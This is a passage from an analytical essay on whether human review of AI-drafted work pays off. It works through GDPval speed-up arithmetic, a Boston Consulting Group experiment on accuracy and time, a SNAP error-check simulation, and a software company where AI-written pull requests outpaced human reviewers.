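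In another part of the experiment, Haiku drafted 20 briefs without planted errors and Sonnet reviewed them, while in a separate arm Sonnet wrote the briefs alone. The final briefs in both arms were free of errors. Haiku's drafts were already correct, so Sonnet checked every line and changed nothing. Having Haiku draft and Sonnet review took 3.2 times as long as letting Sonnet do everything, at 2.2 times the cost. The extra cost can be much higher in longer pipelines such as pAI-Econ-claude, although its gates did find errors.

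Lijo argues that this review was unnecessary. Haiku made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. If the briefs are independent, its error rate is below 2.1 percent with 95 percent confidence. But they came from only 20 sets of company reports. If briefs on the same reports tend to be right or wrong together, the evidence is closer to that from 20 independent briefs, which would rule out only error rates above 14 percent and make the case for skipping review much weaker.

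### Review time limits the speed-up

GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark, uses tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or building a spreadsheet. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's without being told which is which. According to Lijo, OpenAI announced that leading models could complete these tasks about 100 times faster than experts. That figure includes only the time the model takes.

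Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, also calculate what happens when an expert reviews each draft and does the task from scratch if the draft isn't good enough. On average, the task takes an expert 404 minutes and the review takes 109. GPT-5 needs about 4.5 minutes for a draft, and experts preferred its work to the professional's 39 percent of the time. The expected time with AI is

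4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes

Using the model once is only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. If the expert keeps requesting new drafts until one is good enough, the work goes 1.39 times as fast. GPT-4o, an older model, won only 12.5 percent of comparisons, and using it once slowed the work to 0.87 times the speed of an unaided expert.

These figures assume that a failed draft is worthless. Lijo calculates the opposite extreme, in which correcting a failed draft takes no time. The total is then 113.5 minutes and the speed-up is 3.56. For GPT-5, the true speed-up for this workflow should lie between 1.12 and 3.56, depending on how much of a failed draft an expert can reuse.

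Better models bring the speedup closer to its upper limit but can't raise that limit much. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* reports that this later model won or tied 84.9 percent of comparisons. If experts accepted that share of drafts and the times stayed the same, the one-draft workflow would be 2.3 times as fast as an unaided expert. Halving the review time as well would make it 3.4 times as fast. This is almost the speedup that a model would achieve if all its drafts were acceptable and reviews took as long as they do now.

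The 109 minutes come from graders who were assessing a task for the first time, and someone who had commissioned the work might need less time. Patwardhan and colleagues also leave out the time needed to review a professional's work, which makes AI look worse by comparison.

Other omissions favour AI. The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every unsatisfactory draft, which is doubtful given how many errors referees miss. It also leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis. Experts rated about 3 percent of GPT-5's losing drafts as catastrophic. A speed-up of 1.12 saves 44 minutes per task, so a few serious mistakes that reviewers miss in 100 tasks could cancel the gain.

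Telling reviewers where to look may shorten reviews. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated checks on benefit decisions in SNAP, the US food aid programme for low-income households. In one version, staff searched the cases that a statistical model rated most likely to contain errors. In another, they started with specific discrepancies that an AI had flagged and used the risk scores to set the order. Under the main assumptions, review with risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as review with both.

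The simulation assumes that staff need 5 minutes to check a flag, that 80 percent of flags point to real errors, and that staff correct 80 percent of those errors. Each corrected error therefore takes about 8 minutes of staff time, or 31 minutes if only 20 percent of flags are real. The AI also can't flag income that an applicant never reported, because nothing in the file reveals it. Chohlas-Wood describes generative AI's ability to find these errors as largely unproven, so the sevenfold difference justifies testing the approach but doesn't show that it works.

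### What the consultants' time savings cost

The GDPval calculation doesn't measure how many errors remain in the finished work. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) measured both time and correctness in an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. For one task, the consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. A spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but details in a set of interviews changed the right answer. The researchers chose the task because AI would struggle with it.

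| Consultants | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 37.7 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 30.9 minutes |
| GPT-4 and an overview of prompting | 60.0% | 26.2 minutes |

Consultants with GPT-4 and the overview saved 11.5 minutes but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per 100. Dividing the time saved by the added errors gives a break-even cost:

11.5 / 0.245 = 47 minutes

The figure is 49 minutes for those with GPT-4 alone. Lijo concludes that AI was worth using on this task only if catching and undoing a wrong answer took less than about 48 minutes of a consultant's time. A company that invests in the wrong brand would lose far more than the value of that time.

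This threshold is approximate. When Dell'Acqua and colleagues adjust for differences between the groups, such as how quickly people had completed an earlier task, the time saved by GPT-4 alone falls from 6.8 to 4.7 minutes. The break-even thresholds are then about 46 minutes with the overview and 32 without it.

A wrong answer may also be harder to catch if AI helped write it. Graders who didn't know the right answer rated the AI-assisted recommendations as more coherent and persuasive, even when the consultants had reached the wrong conclusion. A client may act on a persuasive wrong recommendation before anyone notices the error, which would raise c.

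The consultants' results fit the model of over-trust but don't prove it. A wrong answer in an experiment does little harm, so even a consultant who judged GPT-4's reliability correctly might have checked very little. On a different set of 18 tasks, chosen because AI was good at them, consultants with AI were about 25 percent faster and produced better work. Those tasks need no break-even cost, because both speed and quality improved.

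### When reviewers run out of time

The calculations so far assume that reviewers' time is available at a fixed price. But a company can increase AI work much faster than it can add experienced reviewers. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can review before it takes effect.

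The company reached the target after ten months. The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

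The total number of pull requests tripled. People reviewed more than twice as many as before, but the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment doubled. After adjusting for size, AI-authored changes took about 20 percent longer to go from the first human review to approval.

Despite this, the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Much of the earlier human review may not have been worth the effort, either because it caught little or because the AI reviewers caught the same errors. Alternatively, the damage may not have appeared yet. He and colleagues caution that their measures miss many defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. They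 consider the results evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though a gradual one remains possible.

The company may not be typical, since it paid for AI tools without limits and had many new projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds a smaller difference in public AI code across 224 organisations. It reports that people reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests without traces of AI, and that the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with traces. Weighting the rates by contributor removed the gap, so a few very active contributors may account for most of it.

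When reviewers are short of time, each minute spent on one draft is taken from another. The search model can account for this by counting each minute of review more heavily. If a minute spent on another draft could save two minutes, the reviewer should leave the current draft when another minute on it would save less than two. With κ = 5 and the earlier costs, this shortens each review by 3.5 minutes and doubles escapes from 0.85 to 1.7 percent of drafts. A shorter review can therefore be the best use of an overloaded reviewer's time even though it lets more errors through. Hiring another reviewer is worthwhile if the errors prevented would cost more than the reviewer's time, but an office can tell only if it keeps auditing some of the work that nobody reviews.
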